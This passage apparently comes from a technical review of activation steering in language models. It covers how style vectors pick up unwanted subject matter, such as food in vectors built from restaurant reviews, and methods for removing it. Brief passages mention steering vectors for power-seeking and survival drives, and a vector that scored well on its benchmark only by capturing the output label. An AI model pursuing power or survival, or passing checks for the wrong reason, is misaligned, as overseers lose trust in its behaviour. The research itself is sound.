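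Banayeeanzade and colleagues did make this comparison. When they raised the requested intensity from medium to high, the share of answers with the target emotion rose by only about three percentage points. But that share measures how often an emotion appears rather than how strong it is, and they found that words like "slightly" and "strongly" did change the perceived tone. Their human study is more direct evidence. Raters compared answers produced by the same method at different intensities, and they identified the intended order more consistently for vectors than for prompts. The raters were the researchers and agreed only moderately, but the result supports the claim that λ gives smoother control.

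Smoother control can still be imprecise. In Diallo and colleagues' results, raising the steering strength λ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the average ratings for anger and fear, and raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 lowered joy by 0.8 points. Uncertainty in the ratings is unlikely to explain all of this, because when people rated the same unsteered text six times, its average joy rating varied only between 2.39 and 2.57. The irregularities more likely come from the texts, since the model writes a different answer at each strength and there were only 19 prompts. Raising λ slightly for one prompt may therefore weaken the emotion, and averages can also hide prompts on which a vector has no effect or the opposite effect.

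The same λ also has a larger effect on some emotions than others. At λ = 0.25, the rating had risen by 3.8 points for disgust, 2.0 for anger and 1.7 for joy. Someone who wanted equal amounts of each emotion would need to calibrate every vector separately. Because text quality declines as λ rises, the usable range of λ is fairly narrow.

One reason for the damage may be that an ordinary style vector has the same strength at every token, as in a + λv. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a form of activation steering in which the strength varies from token to token, more like a + λₜv, with a separate λₜ for each token t. A model prompted for an angry reply can express anger in some words and leave others, such as "the" or a customer's name, almost unchanged. The paper proposes learning these strengths by making steered activations resemble those that a prompt produces.

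Herbster and colleagues took a simpler approach and steered only tokens below a threshold. In the earlier example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), favourable reviews averaged 4.8 and the midpoint between the classes was 2.3. One of their methods would move a token at 2.0, which is below the midpoint, to about 4.8 and leave a token at 4.6 unchanged. Ordinary steering with λ = 0.5 adds 2.5 to both, which moves the second token to 7.1, well beyond the values in the favourable reviews.

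In a test on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, the system prompt contained an instruction to be dismissive or dishonest, and the vectors were used to steer the model back towards compassion or honesty. In single replies, both constant and selective steering largely restored these traits while keeping the text coherent. Prompting alone may not be enough for this use, since the steering has to work against an instruction already in the prompt.

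The methods differed more in conversations of 5 or 10 turns. A constant vector made the models repeat themselves a great deal, both within replies and from one reply to the next. Selective steering caused much less repetition and kept the desired trait. It also did less harm to performance on general benchmarks. The repetition that Konen and colleagues saw in Alpaca-7B is therefore not limited to small, old models. Diallo and colleagues tested only single replies, so their comprehensibility ratings would not have revealed repetition that builds up over a conversation.

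## Domain bias: when a style vector brings its subject matter along

Konen and colleagues noticed that answers steered towards a positive tone with their restaurant vectors seemed to drift towards food, even when the question had nothing to do with restaurants. Sentiment scores could not detect this side effect. It would be an example of domain bias, in which a style vector brings in subject matter from its source texts that the target style doesn't require. For instance, a bank that built a friendly tone from hotel reviews would not want hotel details in its letters about overdrafts.

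### What counts as domain bias

Steering can also change the content of an answer because the style needs it, as when a miserable holiday story needs something to go wrong. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found this in summaries. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. At high strengths, steering towards a positive tone sometimes made a model invent pleasant events, and steering towards a negative tone made it invent unpleasant details. Steering for readability, which can change while the facts stay the same, was less likely to cause inventions. An invented event is a serious error in a summary, but it isn't domain bias, because it supports the tone and need not be connected to the subject of the texts used to make the vector.

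The subject matter may also come from the prompt. An answer about the taste of German bread rolls will mention food with any style vector or none, and even a description of a family's day will probably include some meals.

Finally, the added vector may be so large that the text breaks down. When Braun and colleagues raised the strength past the point where models invented facts, the models began to repeat words closely associated with the steering direction. If a restaurant vector reduced an answer to "tasty tasty tasty", we would learn something about the vector but little about how it affects readable answers.

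A comparison between two vectors for the same style can exclude all of these. Let F be the share of answers that discuss food. The domain bias of a positive restaurant vector is then

B = F(restaurant vector) − F(positive vector from another domain)

Both vectors have to steer answers to the same prompts, at strengths that make the answers equally positive and leave them readable. Mentions of food that result from the prompt, or that any cheerful answer tends to include, then appear in both sets of answers and cancel out.

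### One answer about family life in 1980

Konen and colleagues did not make such a comparison. They asked Alpaca-7B what a typical family's day looked like in 1980 and added the positive Yelp vector at λ = 1.2. The answer mentioned "great food, fun and memorable moments", then described a delicious breakfast and home-made lunches and dinners with a variety of flavours. Apart from some conversation at breakfast, eating seems to be the only activity it described.

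The example is striking, but it is only one output. Konen and colleagues write that the Yelp vectors "often seem" to carry a bias towards food, but they don't count how often this happened. They also don't print an unsteered answer to the same question, so we can't tell how many meals Alpaca would have described without steering. Diallo and colleagues printed an unsteered answer to a very similar question, but it is little help because it came from a different model.

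The choice of prompts could also have contributed to the impression. Seven of the 49 subjective prompts are about food or drink: a comparison of coffee and tea, a comparison of two smoothies, a meal with sentimental value, a vegan order in a steak house, the steps for baking a pizza, the taste of bread rolls, and a muffin recipe. At least a seventh of the answers would therefore mention food or drink, regardless of the vector's effect.

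The other printed answers give mixed evidence. In the happy beach holiday, produced with the same vector at λ = 1, the family tastes "all the delicious food", but many holiday stories mention food. The headphone reviews at λ = 0.6 and 1.2 contain no food. They are probably mislabelled examples of positive steering, and if so, the same vector at the same strength produced both an answer full of food and one with none. A request to review headphones fixes the subject, whereas a request to describe a family's day in 1980 leaves room for the vector to influence which events appear.

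### Why restaurants should cancel, and how food can remain

Positive and negative Yelp reviews are both about restaurants, and subtracting one set from the other cancels whatever they share, so it is puzzling that the resulting vector still encodes food. Food can remain only if the two sets differ in something related to food.

They may differ in how often they discuss it, as in the earlier example of reviews that mention a dish. Suppose u is a sentiment direction and w is a food direction, each of length 1 and at a right angle to the other. Every positive review contributes u to the activation, every negative review contributes −u, and any review that dwells on food also contributes 4w. Suppose further that 70% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones dwell on food. The averages are then

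positive: u + 0.7 × 4w = u + 2.8w

negative: −u + 0.4 × 4w = −u + 1.6w

and the style vector is

v = 2u + 1.2w

The vector's cosine similarity with the food direction is 1.2/√(2² + 1.2²) = 0.51. Adding this vector to improve the mood also moves the activation towards food. The table shows how the result depends on the texts.

| Positive texts that dwell on food | Contrast | Style vector | Cosine with food |
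|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Negative reviews, 40% on food | 2u + 1.2w | 0.51 |
| 70% | Negative reviews, 70% on food | 2u | 0 |
| 40% | Negative reviews, 70% on food | 2u − 1.2w | −0.51 |
| 70% | Neutral texts, none on food | u + 2.8w | 0.94 |
| 100% | Neutral texts, none on food | u + 4w | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, where the contrast is neutral text such as encyclopedia articles, nearly the whole vector points towards food. Konen and colleagues avoided this by contrasting reviews with other reviews.

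Under these assumptions, a fairly small difference between the shares of positive and negative reviews that are about food is enough to bring food into the style vector. If the shares were 56% and 40%, the cosine with the food direction would still be 0.30, far higher than for two random directions. The food direction's length of 4 is an invented number. It assumes that a change of subject moves the activation twice as far as a change from negative to positive, which has length 2. With a shorter food direction, the cosine would be smaller.

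At λ = 1.2, steering would add 2.4u + 1.44w. The 2.4u term is more than the full distance between negative and positive reviews, and the 1.44w term is 36% of the distance between a text that ignores food and one that dwells on it. That much w might be too little to put a meal into a headphone review, but enough to put one into a description of a family's evening. Konen and colleagues steered at three layers, so the total shift would be larger.

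Collecting more reviews does not solve the problem. With 100 texts in each class, half of them about food, the share of food texts would typically differ between the classes by about seven percentage points by chance. With hundreds of thousands of reviews, as in the Yelp corpus, that random difference almost disappears, but any real difference between what happy and unhappy customers write about stays the same size. Konen and colleagues did not report how often each class discusses food, so the 70% and 40% are guesses.

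The corpus has only two classes, so the negative vector is exactly −v, or −2u − 1.2w. This explanation therefore predicts that if the positive vector pushes text towards food, the negative one pushes it away. The printed holiday stories fit this prediction, since only the positive one mentions food. But two stories are far too few to test it, and the negative one is about an assault, so it was unlikely to mention food anyway.

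### When praise belongs to a subject

The vector could also pick up food even when both classes discuss it equally often. Praise for food may have its own direction besides the general direction for praise. The positive average would then contain "delicious" and the negative average "bland", and subtracting one from the other would leave that difference in the vector.

Suppose each word in a small vocabulary has three coordinates, which represent general praise, the subject of food, and praise that applies only to food.

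| Word | General praise | Food as a subject | Praise specific to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bland | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| reliable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| faulty | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting "bland" from "delicious" gives (2, 0, 2). The subject of food cancels out, as the method intends, but the dot product of this vector with "delicious" is 4, while its dot product with "reliable" is 2. If these were the model's output vectors, adding (2, 0, 2) to the final activation would make both words more likely relative to a neutral word, but would favour "delicious" far more. After writing "delicious", the model is likely to mention food.

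Under this explanation, the negative vector should also bring food into the answers, as complaints, rather than reduce mentions of it. Its coordinates are (−2, 0, −2), which favour "bland" over "faulty" by the same margin. The two explanations therefore imply different results for negative steering, and comparing how often food appears in positively and negatively steered answers would help to distinguish them. If both are partly right, their effects would add up for positive steering and oppose each other for negative steering.

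Du and colleagues found that most of the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable text about an event lay outside the shared sentiment direction, which makes it plausible that praise is partly specific to its subject. In a corpus of restaurant reviews, the part of the difference connected with food would recur in many reviews, so averaging would not remove it.

A model may also associate a style with a subject because of its own training. When Konen and colleagues steered an answer about happiness with their Shakespeare vector, it described a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord". The answer steered towards modern English defined happiness without mentioning religion. The corpus pairs each line with a modern paraphrase, so religion should have been about equally common on both sides. The model may have learned that old-fashioned English about the soul tends to be religious,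 and removing differences in subject from the corpus would not remove that association. As with the family in 1980, though, this is only one answer, and the translators may have toned down the religious language.

### Other properties that steering vectors pick up

Labelled examples differ in more than the intended property in other cases besides the restaurant vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as a preference for immediate rewards. They used chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. For each dataset, they computed the difference between the mean activation for answers that show the behaviour and the mean activation for the other answers.

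They then measured the vector's effect on each question. At seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, calculated as the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means that the vector increases the behaviour. The slopes varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets almost half were negative. A vector that seems mildly effective on average may therefore reduce the behaviour on many questions.

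Part of this variation came from irrelevant features of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A", others when it was labelled "B". In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the vectors tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that each label marked the target answer equally often.

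Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors encoded these irrelevant features instead of the behaviour. But if half of the pairs contribute "A minus B" and the other half "B minus A", the labels cancel and the vector has no overall component towards either. The uneven results may instead come from how the model responds to the vector in different contexts. Similarly, balancing the number of positive and negative reviews that mention food might produce a vector that has no food component but still works better on sentences about food. The comparison is limited because Tan and colleagues measured the choice of a single token, and a new subject could not appear in the answers to their questions.

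In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) audited how well models decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct handled valid inferences almost perfectly but failed to recognise any of 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob". The researchers computed a vector from completely unbalanced examples, taking the difference between successful and failed cases, and added it in a late layer. Using it only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy from zero to 100%.

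The model could have reached 100% either by reasoning better or by answering "contradiction" every time. To find out which, Yuan and Vlachos added the same vector to problems that the model had already been solving. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many valid inferences contradictions. The vector had captured the label, because success and failure had coincided with the two output labels. A vector from a principal component analysis of the same kind of data reduced accuracy to 44.2%.

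The paper's account of the vector isn't entirely consistent. Its formula for the label direction points from "contradiction" to "entailment", but adding the vector to Llama had the opposite effect. In Qwen, which already did poorly on the valid inferences, the corresponding test raised accuracy from 45.2% to 74.2%. The drop in Llama's accuracy is still clear evidence that a vector can succeed on its own benchmark for the wrong reason.

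The same weakness affects tests of the restaurant vector. An answer full of "great food" gets a high sentiment score, so it passes a test that measures only sentiment. Researchers can detect the problem by measuring something that the unwanted component changes and the intended one doesn't. Yuan and Vlachos measured accuracy on problems with the other correct label. For a restaurant vector, researchers could measure how often answers about other subjects mention food.

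Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, provide some evidence on how much imbalance in the examples it takes to distort a vector. They studied six behaviours, including power-seeking and a drive for survival, in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each vector they used 800 contrastive pairs and replaced up to 40% of them with pairs for a different behaviour.

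If a share ε of the pairs comes from the other behaviour, the vector becomes

(1 − ε)v₁ + εv₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the clean vectors for the two behaviours. With vectors of equal length at a right angle, replacing 20% of the pairs would give a cosine of 0.24 with the unwanted behaviour, and replacing 40% would give 0.55. The measured vectors did turn towards the injected behaviour, and steering with them made the model more inclined to show it. The intended behaviour mostly survived until 10 to 20% of the data had been replaced, and steering could become much worse beyond that.

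When Anderson and colleagues instead replaced pairs with strings of random characters, the vector became shorter but hardly changed direction, so a larger steering strength could largely compensate. Food in restaurant reviews is more like the injected behaviour, because it recurs in the same form and doesn't average out. But the percentages do not carry over directly. An injected pair contributes a full contrast between one behaviour and its opposite, while food appears in both positive and negative reviews, so only the difference in food content between them remains.

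### Planting a topic on purpose

The closest experiment to the restaurant problem skewed the subject matter of the training data. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from AxBench, the benchmark Wu and colleagues had used to compare steering with prompting. They sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics by their activations and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

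For each concept, they subtracted the mean of all the class averages from the average for that concept, much as Diallo and colleagues did for emotions. They steered the model with the resulting vectors and had a language model score the replies on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. Vectors from the natural mixture scored 0.565, and vectors from the skewed set scored 0.306, which is 46% lower. The skewed-set vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic's direction. Deleting that direction restored the score, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss.

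The cosine helps to explain why control suffered. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic has only √(1 − 0.849²) = 0.53 of its length left for everything else, including the concept. Xenos and colleagues scaled the vectors to a chosen fraction of each activation's length, so the topic took up much of that length. To add as much of the concept as a vector without the topic would, an experimenter would need almost twice the strength, which would also add more of the topic and risk damaging the text.

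The result also allows a rough check on the invented number 4 in the restaurant example, which assumed that food shifts activations twice as much as the change from negative to positive does. A topic that was equally common in every class would have cancelled, so the target examples must have differed in topic from the classes they were compared with. If a fifth of the comparison texts belonged to the planted topic, its share was about 0.7 higher in the target examples. A cosine of 0.849 then implies that the topic shifted activations about 2.3 times as much as the concept did. The restaurant assumption is therefore not excessive, although most AxBench concepts are themselves subjects rather than tones, and a 90% skew is probably much greater than the imbalance in restaurant reviews.

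The score in this test measures loss of control over the reply, not how much of the planted topic leaked into it. A reply could lose marks for missing the concept, wandering from the instruction or being poorly written. Only wandering might reflect the planted topic, and the judge would also mark down a reply that wandered somewhere else. The experiment shows that a skewed corpus puts a topic into the vector and makes the vector worse. It does not show that readers would find the topic in the text, because Xenos and colleagues did not count words from the planted topic in the replies.

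### Studies that count topic words

Several researchers have deliberately steered a model toward a topic and then counted words related to it, as Turner and colleagues did with weddings. Braun and colleagues built vectors for 50 news topics and measured how strongly each topic appeared in the resulting summaries. One of their three measures reduces a summary's words to their dictionary forms, adds up the weights of those typical of the topic, and divides by the total weight of all the topic's typical words.

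For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average topic score was 0.14 without steering, 0.16 at λ = 1 and 0.25 at λ = 2. Subtracting the vector at λ = 2 lowered it to 0.02. A topic component in a vector can therefore change the words in the output, but a moderate amount has little effect when an article already fixes the subject. This is consistent with the headphone reviews, which did not mention food.

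Braun and colleagues also come closest to providing a counterexample. They computed their sentiment vectors from 100 pairs of sentences written by Claude 3 Sonnet. Each pair expressed a positive and a negative opinion about the same topic, drawn from 20 areas ranging from food and fashion to law and philosophy. The algebra implies that such a vector should contain little information about food, because the topic cancels within each pair and praise specific to food affects only the few pairs about food.

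The measurements are consistent with this, but they are limited. Steering for one property generally left the other measured properties unchanged, except that toxicity vectors also made summaries more negative. Sentiment steering, for example, did not noticeably change toxicity. But the topic scores measured how strongly a summary focused on a topic in its news article, and were not designed to detect an unrelated subject carried over from the vector's source texts. The study also had no single-domain sentiment vector for comparison, so it can't show that the variety of topics prevented a bias.

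The researchers who steered informality in nine languages came closer to measuring a side effect of style steering, because they checked how often the output switched to another language. But a language is easier to recognise than a subject, and none of these studies counted food words in answers steered with a vector from restaurant reviews.

### A test for the restaurant vector

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, since recording activations takes only hours and most of the prompts already exist. A suitable test on Alpaca-7B, and on a newer model, could proceed as follows:

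1. Label a sample of Yelp reviews by whether they dwell on food. This would replace the guesses of 70% and 40% with real figures.
2. Compute a positive and a negative vector from the ordinary reviews. Compute another pair from reviews chosen so that equal shares of both classes dwell on food, and a third from reviews of an unrelated product, such as headphones.
3. Remove the seven prompts about food and drink. Generate ten answers to each of the remaining 42 with every vector, without steering, and with a plain request for a positive or negative tone.
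4. Choose a strength for each vector at which the answers are equally positive or negative, and discard strengths that damage the text.
5. Count the answers that discuss food, using a fixed word list and human readers who don't know which vector produced each answer.

The readers are necessary to catch errors from the word lists. "Taste" may refer to music, and an answer about a family gathering may describe a feast without using any listed word. The plain request for a positive tone is equally important, because cheerful answers about family life may tend to mention food even without a vector.

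Ten answers to each of 42 prompts give 420 answers per condition. If the answers were independent, that would be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20% with confidence. But answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the researchers would have to compare the conditions prompt by prompt. They could also check whether food appears mainly in answers to open questions, such as the one about family life, or also in answers to questions with a fixed subject.

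The explanations predict different results. The table gives the expected change relative to answers without steering.

| Explanation | Positive vector, ordinary reviews | Negative vector, ordinary reviews | Positive vector, equal shares of food | Positive vector, headphone reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews discuss food more often | More food | Less food | No change | No change |
| Praise for food has its own direction | More praise of food | More complaints about food | More praise of food | No change |
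| Cheerful answers tend to include food | More food | Less food or no change | More food | More food |

The first two rows describe domain bias, and the third describes an ordinary effect of a good mood. If mentions of food increased only with the vector from ordinary positive reviews, balancing the corpus would be enough to prevent the bias. If they also increased with the vector from a corpus with equal shares of food, but not with the one from headphone reviews, the training texts would have to come from more than one domain.

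## Ways to remove subject matter from a style vector

Researchers can keep subject matter out of a style vector by choosing the texts carefully, or they can compute the vector first and then remove part of it. Some methods require researchers to label the subject of every text or find the direction of an unwanted subject. Others need only a sample of neutral text or the style labels the corpus already has.

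### Balancing the texts

If every style covers the same subjects equally often, the subjects cancel in the subtraction. Researchers who generate their own texts can arrange this from the start, as Sofroniew and colleagues did by using the same 100 topics for every emotion. With an existing corpus, they have to label the subject of each text, compare the styles within each subject and average the results:

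v = (1/K) Σₖ (ā_s,k − ā_S∖s,k)

Here K is the number of subjects, ā_s,k is the average activation for texts in the target style on subject k, and ā_S∖s,k is the average for the other styles on that subject. In the earlier restaurant example, with sentiment direction u and food direction w, positive reviews that dwell on food average u + 4w and negative ones average −u + 4w, so the difference is 2u. Reviews that ignore food give the same difference. The style vector is therefore 2u, with no contribution from w, even though 70% of positive reviews and only 40% of negative ones dwell on food.

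Comparing reviews within each subject works less well when subject and style nearly always occur together. If 950 of 1,000 positive reviews discuss food but only 50 of 1,000 negative ones do, each comparison averages only 50 reviews on one side, and the peculiarities of those 50 strongly affect the vector. If every positive review discussed food and no negative one did, no subject would have both positive and negative reviews to compare.

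Balancing also covers only labeled subjects. Two sets of texts with equal shares of food reviews can still have different shares of long reviews or of reviews about pizza. Balancing doesn't remove praise that is specific to food either, because that requires texts from other domains. Sofroniew and colleagues balanced their topics and still thought that some unrelated properties of the stories probably remained in the vectors.

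The choice of texts used to compute a style vector can prevent some side effects. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small to continue toxic comments less toxically. A vector from "loving" texts reduced toxicity the most, but it also made the continuations more positive. A vector from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the continuations much more positive.

### Subtracting a known subject

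If a researcher knows the direction w of an unwanted subject, and w has length 1, the correction is

v′ = v − (w · v)w

The restaurant vector is v = (2, 1.2), where the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is food. The food direction is w = (0, 1). Their dot product is 1.2, so v′ = (2, 1.2) − 1.2 × (0, 1) = (2, 0), which has the same sentiment component as v and no food component.

This correction restored control in the planted-topic test of Xenos and colleagues. The resulting score was 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 that uncorrected vectors reached with the natural mixture of topics. Subtracting the right direction can therefore work very well.

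Researchers usually have to estimate the subject-matter direction. An obvious way is to subtract the average vector for reviews that ignore food from the average for reviews that dwell on it. But if the reviews that dwell on food are more often positive, the difference also contains sentiment, and removing it removes some of the style. The table shows this calculation for the restaurant example, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

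| Positive reviews on food | Negative reviews on food | Style vector | Estimated food direction, before scaling | Vector after subtraction | Sentiment left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | (2, 1.2) | (0.61, 4) | (1.78, −0.27) | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | (2, 3.2) | (1.6, 4) | (0.62, −0.25) | 31% |
| 95% | 5% | (2, 3.6) | (1.8, 4) | (0.32, −0.14) | 16% |
| 100% | 0% | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 0% |

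In the last row, the estimated food direction and the style vector are identical, so the subtraction leaves nothing. In the other rows, the researcher could avoid the error by estimating the food direction separately among positive and negative reviews and averaging the two estimates. That isn't possible in the last row, where neither the positive nor the negative reviews include both food and non-food reviews.

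Removing even a perfectly estimated food direction also removes some sentiment if the model's own directions for the two overlap. When their cosine is c, the removal leaves a share 1 − c² of the sentiment direction's squared length. A cosine of 0.3 leaves 91%, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that steering with vectors averaged over a model's answers became consistently weaker after the same kind of subtraction removed a component linked to carrying out the behaviour. That removal was deliberate, but a careless estimate of a topic could have the same effect by accident.

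Subtraction also can't remove an association that the model has learned. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. When prompted for the duck style, the trained model also discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers to questions designed to reveal this behaviour, compared with none for a model that had not seen the documents. Steering could also bring out the second behaviour, even after the researchers subtracted its direction from the steering vector. If a model associates Shakespearean English with religion, removing a religion direction from the style vector may fail in the same way.

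Concept erasure similarly corrects activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. Jorgensen and colleagues mention LEACE, a 2023 method of this kind, as a way to narrow what a model can do. For building a style vector, the simplest form of erasure has no advantage over subtraction, because removing w from every activation before averaging gives the same vector as removing it afterwards. Erasing the concept of food while the model writes would be more drastic, because it could also damage answers that need the concept, such as one about the taste of bread rolls.

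### Removing what varies in neutral text

When nobody knows which subjects a vector contains, a sample of neutral text can help remove them. Mean-centring, the method of Jorgensen and colleagues described earlier, subtracts the sample's average, but this alone leaves the subject matter of the target texts in the vector. For example, when the researchers steered Llama-2 7B with a fantasy vector, a story about a boy who plays football turned into one about a magical fairy in the garden.

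Mean-centring came from earlier work on word vectors, in which researchers also removed the strongest directions that remained after subtracting the average. Sofroniew and colleagues took a similar extra step because properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected readings along their vectors. They recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied principal component analysis. They then took as many of the top components as they needed to explain 50% of the variance, and removed these from each emotion vector:

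v′ = v − Σᵢ (pᵢ · v)pᵢ

Each pᵢ is a component of length 1, at a right angle to the others. The formula repeats the earlier subtraction for every component, and nobody has to name what each one represents.

The projection smoothed out some of the fluctuations in the readings from one token to the next. The study's main findings also held with the uncorrected vectors, which makes the findings more credible but means the study provides little evidence that the projection was necessary.

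Whether this method removes a subject depends on how much the subject varies in the neutral text, not on how much of it is in the style vector. In the restaurant example, food shifts an activation by 4. If 10% of the neutral texts are about food, the variance along the food direction is 4² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44. If half are, the variance is 4. So food might be among the top components of one neutral sample but not of another. If the sample never mentions food, the projection won't remove food from the style vector.

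The method can also remove the style. Emotionally neutral dialogues suit emotion vectors because they contain little emotion, but they may still vary in formality and sentence length. The top components could therefore include directions that belong in a writing-style vector. A researcher studying formality would need a sample in which formality stays constant while the subject matter varies.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

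Xenos and colleagues designed Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) to remove subject matter without topic labels. It uses texts in several styles and treats variation that also occurs in the other styles as a likely side effect. The calculation has six steps:

1. Average the activations for each style, then average these averages, giving each style equal weight. Call the result the grand mean.
2. Subtract the grand mean from every activation. For the target style, the average is now δ, which points in the same direction as the equal-weight style vector described earlier.
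3. For each style c, compute a scatter matrix S_c, the average of xxᵀ over its centred activations x. For a direction d of length 1, dᵀS_c d is the average squared value of that style's texts along d. It is large if the texts vary along d or if their average lies far from the grand mean.
4. Subtract the average scatter matrix of the other styles, multiplied by a weight r, from that of the target: A = S_t − r × (average of the other S_c).
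5. Find the eigenvectors of A and keep the k with the highest eigenvalues. These are the directions where the target's scatter most exceeds r times the scatter of the other styles.
6. Project δ onto the directions e₁ to e_k and discard everything else: v = Σᵢ (eᵢ · δ)eᵢ.

The restaurant example shows how this can succeed or fail. Because there are only two classes, their averages lie equally far from the grand mean, on opposite sides. If r = 1, these distances cancel in step 4, and only the scatter within each class affects A. Along sentiment, the scatter is 1 for both classes. Along food, it is 3.72 for positive reviews and 4.20 for negative ones. The positive figure is lower because a 70–30 split is less even than a 40–60 split. When the target is positive, food therefore gets an eigenvalue of −0.48 and sentiment gets 0. With k = 1, the method keeps sentiment and discards food, as intended.

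When the target is negative, the signs are reversed. Food gets an eigenvalue of +0.48, so the method keeps it and discards sentiment. The resulting vector steers answers away from food without changing their tone. Raising r to 2 would fix this, since both vectors would then consist mainly of sentiment. Real activations differ from this example in having thousands of coordinates, and CCS did well even on TruthfulQA, which contrasts only truthful and untruthful statements. But the example shows why the choice of r and k matters and why it helps to have more than two styles. On AxBench, adding 5 to 10 comparison concepts to a single neutral class improved the results markedly, but going from 20 to 50 made them slightly worse.

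CCS cannot separate a subject from a style if the subject occurs only in the target style. Suppose there are seven equally weighted emotions, and all the angry texts, and no others, are about traffic. Along the traffic direction, the angry texts lie 6/7 of the shift away from the grand mean, and the other texts lie 1/7 of the shift away on the other side. The scatter for anger is thus 36 times that of any other emotion. A direction that represented anger itself would show the same ratio, so CCS would have no basis for keeping one direction and discarding the other.

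### How well the correction works

In the planted-topic test, CCS recovered most of the lost control. The table shows average AxBench scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Vector | Natural mixture of topics | One topic over-represented | Cosine with that topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Known topic subtracted | not reported | 0.583 | 0, by construction |

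The 0.62 follows from the report that CCS kept 88% of its score when one topic dominated. CCS already beat the uncorrected vector in the natural mixture, so removing the planted topic doesn't account for all of its advantage. The cosine is more direct evidence that the method suppressed the topic. But the test covered only ten concepts, and a dominant topic is the kind of disturbance the method was designed to handle.

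Xenos and colleagues also compared CCS with other methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In the emotion tests, the models wrote short texts about everyday activities, such as grocery shopping. A language model rated how strongly each text expressed one of seven target emotions, from 0 to 100. The researchers reported the best result for which fluency and relevance to the task both scored at least 85.

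| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Prompting | 66.3 | 76.7 |
| CCS with k = 32 and r = 1 throughout | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| CCS with k and r chosen for each emotion | 80.1 | 89.4 |

CCS also beat prompting and the difference of means for emotions on the third model, Llama-3.1-8B. The improvements are large, and most remain without separate tuning for each emotion. But the prompting baseline was a short instruction to focus on the emotion, while the researchers could choose among eleven strengths for the vectors. A fairer test would also try several prompts of different intensity.

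These gains may not come from removing subject matter. Xenos and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues as the source of their emotion data. If the texts follow that study's design, every emotion already covers the same topics. The tuning also chose r = 0 in 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion. With r = 0, the method ignores the scatter of the other emotions and keeps the directions along which the target's own texts scatter most, so suppressing shared variation cannot explain the improvement in those five cases.

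Prompting remained better at bringing subjects into a reply. On AxBench, Gemma scored 1.03 with prompting, 0.84 with CCS and 0.48 with the difference of means. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, though, CCS declined the least. The share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference of means, which made the model repeat itself in loops. A constant vector therefore doesn't always cause the repetition that Herbster and colleagues observed. The comparison used only five concepts and 30 conversations for each method.

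In a human study, 23 people rated 296 replies without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings put the five methods in the same order as the automatic judge's scores. CCS averaged 1.01 with both the human raters and the automatic judge, while the next-best method averaged 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. Most replies had only one rater, and when several people rated the same reply, they gave identical scores for the presence of the concept only 55% of the time. The study covered AxBench concepts rather than emotions and did not include prompting, so it supports the claim that CCS beats other vectors, but not that it beats prompting.

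The work is a preprint, and four of its five authors list the company Tavus among their affiliations. The authors plan to release the code and data after a journal or conference accepts the paper, and no independent group appears to have tested the method yet. The benchmarks also don't measure unwanted subject matter. A story that abandoned its task would get a lower relevance rating, but a story about grocery shopping that mentioned too many meals would not.

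### Splitting a vector into named features

Researchers can describe many features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in words. If a style vector contained a feature labelled "restaurant meals", deleting that feature would seem easy.

In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this for five behaviours, including flattery and a preference for immediate rewards. They computed difference-of-means vectors for Llama-3-8B from only 50 pairs of examples per behaviour. They then listed the features that were more active in examples of the behaviour and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature as relevant or irrelevant, based on its description. On average, it accepted 7.6 features and rejected 104. For immediate rewards, the accepted features concerned urgency and temptation, while the rejected ones included government,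 numbers and expressions of gratitude.

The researchers subtracted a weighted sum of the rejected features and added new features whose descriptions resembled the accepted ones. The table shows how often answers to open-ended questions displayed the intended behaviour.

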